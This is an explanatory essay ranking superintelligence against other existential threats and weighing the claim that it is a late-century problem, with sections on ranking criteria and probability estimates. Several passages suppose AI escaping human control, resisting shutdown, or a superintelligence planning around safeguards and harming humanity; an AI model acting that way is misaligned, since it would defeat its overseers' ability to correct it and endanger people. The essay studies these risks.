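# Ranking superintelligence against other existential threats, and whether it is a problem for the second half of the century

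## What is being ranked, and the claim that superintelligence is a late-century threat

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe within a given period. Researchers who compare the sources of this risk usually look at nuclear war, natural and engineered pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task.

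Specialists have ranked superintelligence anywhere from first to outside the top ten among existential threats. Some of those who rank it low add that it is a problem for the second half of the twenty-first century. To assess that claim, readers need to know what each specialist is ranking, because they often rank different things.

### Extinction, catastrophe and collapse

Existential catastrophe is a wider term than extinction. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave UnHerd the example of a global totalitarian surveillance state that nobody could ever overthrow. Billions of people might live under such a state, but if it were bad enough it would still be an existential catastrophe, because it would permanently prevent any better future.

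A global catastrophe, by contrast, is a worldwide disaster from which humanity could recover. Some surveys set the threshold at the death of 10% of humanity. Huw Price, a philosopher who was then academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gave the influenza of 1918 to 1920 as an example in interviews published by the Templeton World Charity Foundation. A new pathogen on that scale would put millions of lives at risk, but humanity would survive. Price also retold an argument by the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought most people badly underestimate how much worse it would be for a disease to kill everybody than to kill 98% of humanity. Killing the last 2% would also prevent all later lives, possibly many billions of them. Ranking threats by deaths this century can therefore produce quite a different order from ranking them by existential risk.

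Price counts anything that would set civilisation back to the dark ages as an existential risk, but Bostrom thinks many collapses would not qualify, because civilisations have fallen and risen before. The disagreement matters most for nuclear war. A war that wrecked industrial society would be enough on Price's wording, while on Bostrom's one would also have to show that the survivors could never rebuild. The usual definition requires the same, because it includes the word "permanent".

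The AI terms also need careful definition. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, but it was useless at other tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge centre's executive director at the time, pictured a Mars rover that needs no instructions beyond "look for something interesting" and then forms its own hypotheses and runs the experiments. A rover with the all-round ability of a good field scientist would be AGI but not superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns on this danger, uses "superintelligence" only for AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. MIRI predicts that superintelligence will follow quickly after AGI, and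 anyone who uses the two terms as synonyms is assuming that this prediction is correct.

"Runaway" is a narrower term still, meaning AI improving AI so fast that humans lose control. The rapid improvement itself is called an intelligence explosion. Bostrom described superintelligence without a runaway in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Kathleen Miles's interview with him about his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his "multipolar" scenario, the transition is slower and many systems are at roughly the same level. People are still in danger, because digital minds can copy themselves in a minute and could multiply until wages fell below what a human needs to survive. Estimates of the danger from a runaway don't include this scenario.

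### The threats

Nuclear war is the threat with the longest record of near misses. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled operators mistaking flocks of geese for incoming missiles, and somebody loading a training tape into the wrong computer. A commission of *The Lancet* counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, according to Common Dreams' October 2026 news report *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. War could become an existential catastrophe through food shortages, and the commission expects famine even in regions far from the fighting. Martin Rees, the astronomer and former president of the Royal Society who helped to set up the Cambridge centre, thinks smaller arsenals have made a catastrophe on the Cold War scale less likely. He adds that a standoff between new superpowers could revive the danger later this century.

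The distinction between global and existential catastrophe matters most for pandemics. Rees fears engineered pandemics most. A nuclear bomb requires large special-purpose facilities that inspectors can find, whereas a dangerous pathogen requires only small equipment that has innocent uses and that many university laboratories already own. But Price and Catherine Rhodes, who studied biological governance at the centre, both doubted that a pathogen alone would end humanity. To find one that might, Price had to imagine a virus that attacked every species of grass, a family that includes wheat, rice and maize. Rhodes thought an outbreak would have to coincide with other disasters, or with societies that failed to adapt in time. She considered state weapons programmes a greater threat than terrorists, who lack the sophistication.

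Unlike both, climate change is already under way. MIT Technology Review's *Don't worry, the earth is doomed* (2020) gave a projected rise of 2.6 to 4.8 °C by the end of the century under high emissions. The existential worry concerns tipping points, past which a change continues whatever people do. Rees gave the example of Greenland's ice cap. Warming much beyond two degrees might start a melt that nobody could stop, and the sea would rise by five to seven metres. That would be a huge and permanent loss, though some way short of extinction.

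Asteroids and supervolcanoes serve mostly as a baseline. An asteroid impact wiped out the dinosaurs about 65 million years ago, and according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, an eruption about 70,000 years ago nearly wiped out humans. Rees pointed out in the New Statesman (2014) that the annual risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes is not growing. Asteroids could also be deflected, since a push of a millimetre per second a few years before impact would be enough to make one miss.

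Superintelligence has no such record, and the case that it could cause a catastrophe rests on an argument about goals. Price explained that engineers build AI systems to maximise some complicated function of many variables. A machine may find a way to do this that follows its makers' instructions exactly but changes a variable nobody thought to mention, such as the amount of oxygen in the atmosphere. He compared this to the older story of King Midas, who could not eat because he had not worded his wish precisely enough.

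Superintelligence is a narrower threat than AI in general. The *Lancet* commission's category, "malicious use" of AI, covers bioweapon design and ransomware as well as loss of control to an unaligned AGI. MIT Technology Review gave AI a risk of up to 10% in the coming century, and tied the figure more to misuse and poor development than to computers overtaking society. Neither source gives an estimate for superintelligence itself, though both are easy to quote as if they did.

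### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea of a runaway goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, and discussed machine intelligence with him on their evenings off. In a 1965 paper, Good argued roughly as follows.

1. Suppose people build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity.
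2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine can design better machines than human engineers can.
4. Those machines are better designers still, and each round of improvement makes the next one easier. The result is an intelligence explosion.
5. Human intelligence is soon far behind, and people have nothing left that they need to invent.

In his best-known sentence, quoted in Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Good calls the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The danger depends entirely on that condition, because with a docile machine, steps 1 to 5 describe an intelligence explosion that stays under human control.

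The first three steps follow almost from the definition. The conclusion depends mainly on step 4, which could fail. A better designer makes faster progress only if the difficulty of finding the next improvement does not grow faster than the designer's ability, and if the work does not have to wait for chips, electricity or slow experiments. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objects that sixty years have passed without empirical validation of the hypothesis. This is a fair objection to treating step 4 as established, but it is weaker as evidence that the step is false. Good's explosion begins only once a machine surpasses the best human designers, so the years before that would look much the same whether he was right or wrong.

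Good's argument also does not include a date. He described what would follow from an ultraintelligent machine, and a person can accept all of it while expecting the machine in 2035, in 2085 or never.

### Three colleagues, three orders

The journalist Richard Sergay conducted the Cambridge interviews in about 2017. He asked Rees to rank the risks, naming biology, cyber attacks, AI and the environment. Rees said his ranking depended on the time scale. In the short term he was very worried about the misuse of biology and cyber attacks on networks such as power grids. In the long term he worried about the loss of biodiversity and the climate passing its tipping point. He did not mention AI in his answer. Earlier in the interview he had granted that nobody would call a computer takeover impossible, and that researchers should keep the possibility in mind as they make AI more powerful. But he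 counted himself among those who think it "rather remote in the future".

Rees has been consistent about this. He told Scientific American that "bioerror and bioterror" ranked highest on his personal register for the next 10 to 20 years, and in the University of Bath's *The World in 2050 and Beyond* (2017) he gave the same concerns a timeframe of 10 or 15 years. Some years later, on the podcast Keen On America, he was still "very skeptical" of an AI takeover.

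Rees's order is limited as evidence about existential risk, though, as he would probably admit. In Undark's *On Humanity’s Tenuous Future*, he called it most unlikely that anything would wipe out the species and said he expected a bumpy century with serious setbacks. His list sorts global catastrophes by how soon they might come. Sorting by nearness can produce odd results if one reads it as a ranking of existential threats. For example, the near-term group in MIT Technology Review's 2020 list includes data theft, which nobody thinks will end humanity.

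When Sergay asked how big the risks were, Price guessed "somewhere in the range of naught to 10 percent" this century for both AI and synthetic biology. He warned that he was a philosopher and had the figure mostly from talking to people who knew more. Because he gave the same range for both, it can't be used to rank them, and its lower bound of zero seems inconsistent with his description of both risks as non-negligible. Price did distinguish the two by their possible outcomes. He saw synthetic biology as promising many moderate benefits, with a small chance of disaster. AI's outcomes looked U-shaped to him, with utopia at one end, dystopia at the other and little in between. He took the thought from Good, who had joked that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes, "although the sign is uncertain". Asked which risk worried him most for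 his grandchildren, Price chose AI.

Rhodes put climate change above the technological risks because a tipping point seemed quite probable to her. Among those risks, she thought biological threats, taken alone, might rank below general AI. Her colleagues at the same research centre, Rees and Price, had started with biology and AI respectively. The three hardly contradicted one another, since Rees was sorting by date, Price by the worst outcome and Rhodes by likelihood.

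### The late-century claim

The plainest statement of the claim about timing comes from Oxford. In July 2016 the Financial Times profiled Bostrom's institute, which put runaway superintelligence at the top of its own list of existential threats. The profile, *Artificial intelligence* (Thornhill, 2016), also quotes a sceptical academic who had worked with Bostrom and did not want to criticise him publicly. The academic said runaway superintelligence "would not even be in the top 10" of their own ranking, and in the next sentence called it "a second half of the 21st century problem". The academic did not explicitly connect the two remarks, but the one about the date makes most sense as a reason for the low rank.

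Nobody in the Cambridge interviews went that far. Price did recall that surveys of AI experts tended to put AGI in the second half of the century, with a very wide spread, but he concluded that society should prepare in case those who expected it within about thirty years were right.

A fuller version of the claim adds that the seeds of the danger are being sown now. The anonymous academic said nothing of the kind in the words that Thornhill printed. The thought is more at home among people who want early work on safety, such as Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argued that design choices made early would decide how well people understood later systems. Put together, the position contains three separate propositions:

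- The danger from superintelligence falls mainly after 2050.
- People are laying its causes now.
- Because the danger is late, it deserves a lower rank.

The claim about the date is an empirical forecast, and it is easy to test it against forecasts of a different event. Price's surveys concerned AGI, while the academic was talking about runaway superintelligence, which might follow AGI within months or after decades. People who worry about superintelligence may also expect it to arrive late. Bostrom, talking to Miles about what he considered perhaps the biggest danger of all, was willing to presume that superintelligence would not arrive until the second half of the century, and asked what humanity could do with the time. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the best-known people to raise concerns about AI, chose "more than 25 years" when the AI researcher Oren Etzioni surveyed experts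 on when superintelligence would arrive. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which Russell co-wrote, reports his answer to show that people can think superintelligence is far off and still worry about it.

A comparison with climate change shows that present causes do not settle a threat's rank either. The worst effects of climate change would come late in the century, but its causes are at work today, and few people would rank it lower because those effects are late. Physics connects today's carbon dioxide emissions to future temperatures. No comparable law connects a design choice or a company's policy in the 2020s to the behaviour of a superintelligence decades later, so that link needs its own argument.

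The remaining step in the argument is that a late threat should rank low. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) defends a similar claim. It argues that runaway AI will require a significant scientific advance that nobody can anticipate, while existing AI is already doing concentrated harm and is sure to worsen inequality. Society can reduce these existing harms today, so they should come first. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) reaches a similar view but grants that protective measures will become necessary as AI approaches general intelligence. Both are arguments about where to spend effort, so a reader could accept either one and still believe that superintelligence is the largest existential risk of the century.

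Etzioni made a more direct comparison in September 2026. He told Broad and Metz, in the New York Times article *AI could possibly end humanity*, that "we are very far away" from AI that resists its makers' attempts to shut it down. He said that if he had to choose between an escaped AI that killed millions and an escaped virus that did so, he would worry about the virus. But the death of millions is a global catastrophe, not extinction, and someone could agree with him and still rank AI above viruses as an extinction risk.

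Bostrom's reply to this line of thought, in his conversation with Thornhill, was that the case for early work is "not sensitive to one's level of optimism". Whether the risk is 1% or 80%, he thought, it would be stupid to reach the brink of human-level AI and discover that it was too late to keep control. This argument is persuasive if work done decades ahead is of any use when the machine arrives. It is less persuasive if the critics are right that nobody can foresee the decisive advance, because safeguards designed before that advance may not suit the machine that is eventually built. The dispute then depends on lead time, the years between starting work on a safeguard and having it in use, so knowing the date of arrival would not be enough to settle it.

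## Choosing the criteria for a ranking

Rees, Price and Rhodes gave three different orders because each had chosen a different criterion. Anyone who makes a ranking has at least eight criteria to choose from, and each answers its own question:

- Probability: how likely is the threat to cause an existential catastrophe by a stated date?
- Severity: how many people would it harm, and how badly?
- Permanence: could humanity ever recover?
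- Nearness: when would the catastrophe come?
- Lead time: how long would a safeguard take to prepare?
- Neglectedness: how little are people already doing about the threat?
- Tractability: how far would extra work reduce it?
- Understanding: how much do researchers know about the way it would happen?

The size of a danger depends on its probability, severity and permanence. Neglectedness and tractability help to show where extra effort would do the most good. A threat can rank high on size and low on the value of extra effort, or the reverse, so a ranking is hard to interpret unless its author says which it measures.

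### Bostrom's grid of scope and severity

Bostrom drew the best-known chart for judging severity and permanence together. His first version, in *Existential Risks* (2002), had six cells, with three rows for the size of the group at risk (personal, local or global) and two columns for intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car was personal and endurable, a genocide was local and terminal, and an existential risk was global and terminal. He added that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if people's actions can change its probability. This rule is sensible for choosing what to work on but odd for measuring danger, because it rates a preventable catastrophe as more serious than an equally likely unstoppable one.

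In Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the seriousness of a risk depends on three variables: scope, severity and probability. The paper plots the first two on a grid. Scope rises from personal to local, global, trans-generational (affecting numerous generations) and pan-generational (affecting all or almost all future generations). Severity rises from imperceptible to endurable to crushing (causing death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life). An existential risk is at least pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity.

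A short-lived global tyranny, for example, belongs in the global row and the crushing column. A surveillance state that nobody could ever overthrow might be no worse for each person living under it, but it belongs in the pan-generational row because it would never end.

The importance of that last row depends on what Bostrom explicitly assumes, which is that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it is lived or whether the person exists yet. Given these assumptions, the people who might live in later centuries count for far more than the present population. Someone who thinks that preventing future births wrongs nobody would still call extinction terrible, since it would kill everyone alive, but would see a much smaller difference between extinction and a disaster that killed almost everyone.

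The grid cannot rank threats by itself, because it sorts outcomes and a single threat can have many. A nuclear war might be a local disaster, a global one or the end of the species, so it could appear in several cells. Superintelligence, an engineered pandemic and nuclear war could all fall in the existential cell, and the grid doesn't show which is most likely to end up there. Bostrom notes that probability would need a third axis.

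There is also a problem with the rows. *A New Typology of Risks*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points out that in an earlier version of the grid, "personal", "local" and "global" describe how far harm reaches in space, while "trans-generational" describes how long it lasts. This objection seems right, because a disaster that permanently destroyed one people and its culture would be local in space but endless in time, and one axis cannot show both. Treating severity and permanence as separate criteria avoids this problem.

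### Periods, dates and lead times

A probability means little without the period it covers, and the choice of period can reverse a ranking. Suppose, using invented figures, that threat A has an annual risk of 0.01%, where annual risk is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Threat B has no risk until the end of 2060 and an annual risk of 0.1% after that. From 2026 to 2050, A is the greater danger because B cannot happen. From 2026 to 2100, B is the greater danger, with a total risk of about 4% compared with about 0.7% for A.

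Asteroids are like threat A, since their annual risk is not growing. If the late-century claim is right, superintelligence is more like threat B. The claim would then be a good reason to rank superintelligence low for the next 25 years, but a much weaker reason to rank it low for the century.

If a ranking covers a fixed period, there is little need for a separate criterion of how soon a threat might arrive, because the probability already excludes anything that would happen after the period ends. Giving nearer threats extra weight counts the date twice. Some people may still want to do this, perhaps because they care more about people alive today or because they trust forecasts for 2035 more than forecasts for 2085. They should say so, since readers would otherwise assume the threats are ranked by size.

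A later threat can be more urgent than an earlier one if its safeguard has a longer lead time. Work has to start by the date of the threat minus that lead time. A safeguard that takes 50 years has to be started by 2030 if the danger arrives in 2080, while one that takes five years can wait until 2035 if the danger arrives in 2040. Some measures may also have a deadline before the danger arrives. For example, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion. The argument for acting early on superintelligence depends on whether its safeguards have long lead times, which is a separate question.

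### How well a threat is understood

Astronomers can describe an asteroid impact in some detail, but nobody has observed a superintelligence. Bostrom argues against ranking the threats with good evidence first, because a probability may be hard to measure without being small. He compares the situation to standing outside a cave without knowing whether a hungry lion lives there. A sensible person treats the cave as unsafe even though it may be empty.

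He supports this with a point that he takes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg. Suppose an analysis concludes that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The analysis itself might contain a mistake, so the full probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the analysis is sound) × P(the analysis is sound) + P(catastrophe if the analysis is flawed) × P(the analysis is flawed)

As a hypothetical example, suppose an analysis gives a catastrophe one chance in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it is, the risk from a flawed analysis is one in a million. That is about a thousand times the original estimate, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

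This argument is strongest against people who claim to know that superintelligence is harmless. It doesn't show that every poorly understood threat deserves a high rank, because an analysis that predicts disaster can also be flawed. If someone calculates a 90% risk from a long chain of reasoning, allowing for mistakes in the chain will usually lower the figure. Poor understanding is therefore a reason to distrust both very high and very low estimates.

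Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by assessing risks by the value of acting on them rather than the size of the danger. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, mention an earlier proposal to classify existential risks by how urgently they need prevention, and another by Baum and Barrett to measure them by the expected benefit of preventive measures. But estimating the expected benefit of preventing a catastrophe still requires some idea of how likely it is, so the uncertainty remains.

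### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, usually choose between problems by asking about their scale, neglectedness and tractability. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide by a non-profit that gives career advice, looks for problems that are big, neglected and solvable. The usual way to make this precise is to give each term a unit:

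- Scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person

When someone multiplies the three, "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources" each appear once on the top and once on the bottom, so they cancel:

Scale × tractability × neglectedness = good done ÷ extra person

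The same formula works with an extra dollar in place of an extra person. For existential threats, "good done" could be how much the work reduces existential risk over the century.

80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend and keeping control of them if they don't. One more person increases that workforce by 0.1%. Suppose that solving 1% of the problem does 500 units of good, and that a 1% increase in resources solves 0.2% of it. The extra person then does 500 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 10 units of good. If the field grew to 10,000 people and nothing else changed, an extra person would increase it by only 0.01% and do one unit of good. Superintelligence would then fall in a ranking of priorities, even though the scale of the problem would be the same.

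Climate change ranks low on this kind of list partly because it is less neglected than other threats. 80,000 Hours puts philanthropic spending on it at roughly $6–10 billion a year as of 2024, and says it receives over ten times more investment than engineered pandemics. The risks of advanced AI are at the top of the 80,000 Hours list, but that category is broader than superintelligence. It includes dictators using AI to concentrate power, which wouldn't require a superintelligence or a runaway AI.

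Tractability is the hardest of the three to estimate, especially for a machine that nobody has built. It also depends on which measures people are willing to consider. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise many existential risk researchers for dismissing bans and moratoriums on dangerous technologies as infeasible without properly defending that view. Their counterexample is weather modification, which the United States used during the Vietnam War to try to extend the monsoon season and disrupt enemy supply chains. A 1976 convention against its hostile use seems to have curtailed further research. This is only one case, and AI is worth far more money than weather modification. Still, someone who thinks governments could stop the development of superintelligence should give it a higher tractability score than someone who considers only technical research.

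The formula is useful for deciding where to put the next person or dollar, but it can't show whether superintelligence is the largest existential threat. Two people could agree on how much existential risk each threat poses and still get different rankings from the formula, because one of them thinks AI safety work achieves very little.

### Torres's Great Challenges

Torres (2018), in *Facing disaster*, offers a shortlist of three "Great Challenges" that deserve immediate attention:

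- Environmental degradation, which includes climate change and the loss of biodiversity.
- The spread of unprecedented destructive power across society through dual-use technologies, meaning technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses.
- Misaligned superintelligence, which Torres describes as algorithms with the wrong values that exceed human-level intelligence in every cognitive domain.

These headings group threats by their causes. Engineered pandemics fall under the second, along with any other weapon that a small group might learn to build. Nuclear war between great powers does not fit neatly under any heading, since the weapons are old and a few states hold them. Asteroids and supervolcanoes do not fit either.

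Torres surveys the greatest dangers of the whole century, so superintelligence could belong on the list even if it arrived late. A distant threat can still deserve attention now, so the call for immediate attention is consistent with the late-century claim. According to Torres, each challenge is sufficient to cause a significant loss of the future's expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. That judgement about the stakes holds whether the loss comes in 2040 or 2090. Unless there is a real chance of early arrival, whether the attention has to be immediate depends on how long preparation takes.

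### Classifying threats by how they do harm

Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, took a different approach. They were not trying to put threats in order, although their co-authors included Rees and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had both compared threats in the Cambridge interviews. They break each scenario into three parts:

1. The critical system that the threat damages. A critical system is one whose disruption, past a certain limit, could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. There are seven groups, from physical and biogeochemical systems through cells, organs and whole organisms to ecosystems and the technology on which societies depend.
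2. The way in which the harm spreads worldwide. It may be naturally global, like the dust from a large impact, or it may travel through human networks such as air travel and the internet. It may also copy itself, as viruses and computer worms do.
3. The failure to prevent or limit the harm. Individuals may think too much about the short term, institutions may have bad incentives, and countries may fail to cooperate.

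In a catastrophic asteroid impact, for example, people fail to deflect the asteroid, dust spreads around the world, and the loss of sunlight ruins the global food system.

The main advantage of this scheme is that it reveals safeguards that would work against several threats. Asteroids, supervolcanic eruptions and nuclear war could all reduce sunlight and cause mass starvation. Ways of producing food without sunlight would help after any of them, so developing them may deserve more attention than it would get from people who studied each threat separately. Avin and colleagues add that usefulness against several threats does not automatically make a measure a higher priority, since priority also depends on the measure's cost and effectiveness and the probability of the threats.

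The scheme is less informative about superintelligence. One of the eight example scenarios is weaponised AI, which people could use against each other without any runaway. A superintelligence with goals of its own might damage almost any critical system, depending on what it wanted. The vanishing oxygen in Price's example would be a biogeochemical failure, but an attack through a pathogen or the power grid would belong in other categories. A backup food supply would be a poor defence against a machine that noticed it and planned around it. This leaves prevention, and Avin and colleagues say that ordinary disaster response is inadequate when there is little time to react and no second chance.

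### Cremer and Kemp's objections

Cremer and Kemp object both to the usual definition of existential risk and to the threats that researchers tend to put first.

Cremer and Kemp object that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe contains contested values. His 2013 paper includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. If people lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress, that would be an existential catastrophe under his definition, in the same category as extinction by nuclear war next year. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find this unintuitive, though they also say that researchers need far more evidence about what the public wants from the distant future.

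The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses a less specific definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then reflect at length on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that people must first have some idea of what that potential is to know which events threaten it. They add that a vague definition can be worse than Bostrom's in one respect, because it hides the values that he states.

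This problem is especially acute for superintelligence. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not just *Homo sapiens*. If a superintelligence killed every human and then built a flourishing civilisation of machines, intelligent life from Earth would have survived. Whether this was an existential catastrophe would then depend on whether the machines' future was desirable, though most people would presumably call it a catastrophe regardless.

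The other objection is that researchers have to imagine how something could kill everyone in order to decide whether it could. Cremer and Kemp argue that this favours speculative threats like AI, where little evidence exists to rule a story out, over threats like climate change, where there is much more data. They warn that a field in search of one hazard that kills everybody "will end up writing science fiction". Bostrom himself has warned of a similar "good-story bias", which he says can make boring scenarios seem too far-fetched to take seriously. Beard and Torres (2024) quote the passage in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*.

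80,000 Hours points out that even the worst cases in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's sixth report, with 6 °C of warming, leave most of the Earth habitable, and concludes that climate change is unlikely to end civilisation. Cremer and Kemp think it is wrong to add up the expected damage and ask whether it would kill everyone. They would ask how much warming increases the overall likelihood of extinction, including through its effects on societies that are already vulnerable. This is a fair correction, but it applies to AI as well, so a proper comparison would include how both AI and climate change could make war or pandemics more likely.

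One reply to the objection about values is to rank threats only by their risk of causing human extinction. Almost everyone can agree that extinction would be bad without a theory of humanity's potential. Cremer and Kemp largely accept this, calling extinction a point of convergence and saying that universal extinction risks are generally easier to identify than universal existential risks. They also cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future births. She and Bostrom could use the same ranking despite disagreeing about why extinction is bad.

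Ranking threats by extinction risk still involves a value judgment, if only in deciding that extinction is what matters. It also leaves out outcomes such as permanent tyranny, a collapse from which nobody rebuilds, and a superintelligence that keeps people alive but takes away all their power. More importantly, it doesn't answer the objection to speculative threats and may strengthen it, because a story about a superintelligence can always include a way to kill the last survivors, while severe warming has no obvious way of doing so. The sensible course is probably to make two rankings, one for extinction and another for existential catastrophe, and to say how much of each estimate rests on evidence.

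### Which criteria favour superintelligence

The choice of criteria affects superintelligence's rank in predictable ways but does not determine it. The table leaves out probabilities and is based on comparing superintelligence with the other main threats.

| Criterion | Effect on superintelligence's rank | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Raises it | A hostile superintelligence could pursue survivors, which a pathogen or a change in climate cannot do |
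| Permanence | Raises it | People might never regain control from a more capable system |
| Length of the period | Raises it if long, lowers it if short | A period that ends in 2050 excludes most of the danger if the late-century claim is right |
| Nearness | Lowers it if the late-century claim is right | Nuclear war could happen at any time |
| Lead time | Raises it if safeguards take decades | Work may have to start long before the machine exists |
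| Neglectedness | Raises it, especially against climate change | About 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control |
| Tractability | Disputed | People disagree about whether early research or a ban would work |
| Understanding | Lowers it for those who put well-evidenced threats first | Nobody has observed a superintelligence |

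## Estimating the probability of each threat

Ranking threats by size requires a probability for each, and no single method works for all of them. Large asteroids have hit the Earth often enough for scientists to work out a frequency. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so estimates of that risk combine a few close calls with models of what might follow. Superintelligence has no history to draw on. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 66 sources and found that researchers' choice of method depends strongly on the threat they study, and that every source on AI relied on subjective opinion.

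### Natural hazards and the record of survival

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) derives a limit on the total risk from natural hazards from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. This method covers hazards that nobody has discovered yet, which would be left out if the risk from each known hazard were estimated separately and added up.

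Suppose that the annual risk of extinction from all natural causes together is constant, and call it μ. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − μ, and the chance of surviving t years in a row is (1 − μ) multiplied by itself t times. For a small μ this is very close to:

P(surviving t years) = e^(−μt)

With t = 200,000, a high annual risk makes humanity's survival hard to believe:

- At 1 in 14,000 a year, μt is about 14.3, and the chance of surviving this long is less than one in a million.
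- At 1 in 87,000 a year, μt is about 2.3, and the chance is about one in ten.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 adds up to about 0.1% over a century. If they start from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the second limit falls to 1 in 870,000. These are upper limits, so the true risk could be far lower. If the risk were as high as the second limit, the chance of surviving this long would be one in ten, but this doesn't mean there is a one-in-ten chance that the risk is that high.

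The frequencies of known hazards mostly fit these limits. An asteroid at least 5 km across hits Earth about once in 6 million years. Supervolcanoes are much more frequent, with one recent estimate putting eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres at one every 17,000 years. Most of these eruptions probably do not endanger the species, so the frequency of a hazard can be much higher than the frequency of extinction from it. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that the eruption of about 70,000 years ago nearly wiped out humans, but this is disputed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite archaeological evidence that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most other great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time.

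An obvious objection is that if a species needs a very long time to develop science, any species that studies its own past will find a long record of survival, however dangerous that past was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by adding a step to their model, the point at which a species becomes able to study its own record. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, even if the step takes an extremely long time on average.

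Suppose, for example, that the annual risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000 and that science takes a million years to appear on average. Nearly every species would die out before developing science. The few that did develop it would typically have done so within about 1,000 years, because slower species would be gone. Their scientists would find only a short record of survival, so the long record that human scientists find is evidence that the risk was low.

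The objection works only if every species would take about the same long time to develop science. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This evidence is indirect, because being able to make art is far from being able to date fossils. The extinction rates of other mammals provide a better check, since human observers would exist whether or not some other species had died out. Those rates also fit the limits.

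The bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, so it does not apply to new technologies. People have lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years. If t = 80, the one-in-ten limit is an annual risk of about 3%, which would make extinction within a century more than 90% likely. Hardly anyone believes the risk is that high, but the survival record alone can't rule it out. For superintelligence, t is zero and the formula gives no limit.

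Some natural risks have changed too, because air travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed local. The bound is still of some use here. Anyone who claims that natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year would have to believe that modern conditions have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 under the strictest limit.

### Nuclear war

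A nuclear war has to happen before it can cause extinction, so the estimate has two parts:

P(extinction from nuclear war) = P(nuclear war) × P(extinction if there is a nuclear war)

Researchers have worked mostly on the first part. Martin Hellman, for example, multiplied the probabilities of four events that could lead from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis to a nuclear war. Others have drawn fault trees, a tool from safety engineering. The analyst puts the disaster at the top of a diagram and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. If two independent failures must both happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If either would be enough, adding them gives approximately the right answer. A simple fault tree can give a badly wrong estimate if the failures are related. For instance, a diplomatic crisis makes a false alarm more dangerous and officers less willing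 to wait.

Close calls can help estimate the risk when the record contains no wars. Beard and colleagues describe an argument by the risk analyst Gordon Woo, which they illustrate with an asteroid that has a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year. A hundred years of records would most likely contain no impact, so counting only impacts would underestimate the risk. Near misses would reveal it. The nuclear accidents and close calls that the *Lancet* commission counted are useful for the same reason, but they are harder to interpret because, unlike an asteroid's path, they depend on human decisions. A false alarm that an officer correctly dismissed may be evidence of luck or of a safeguard that worked.

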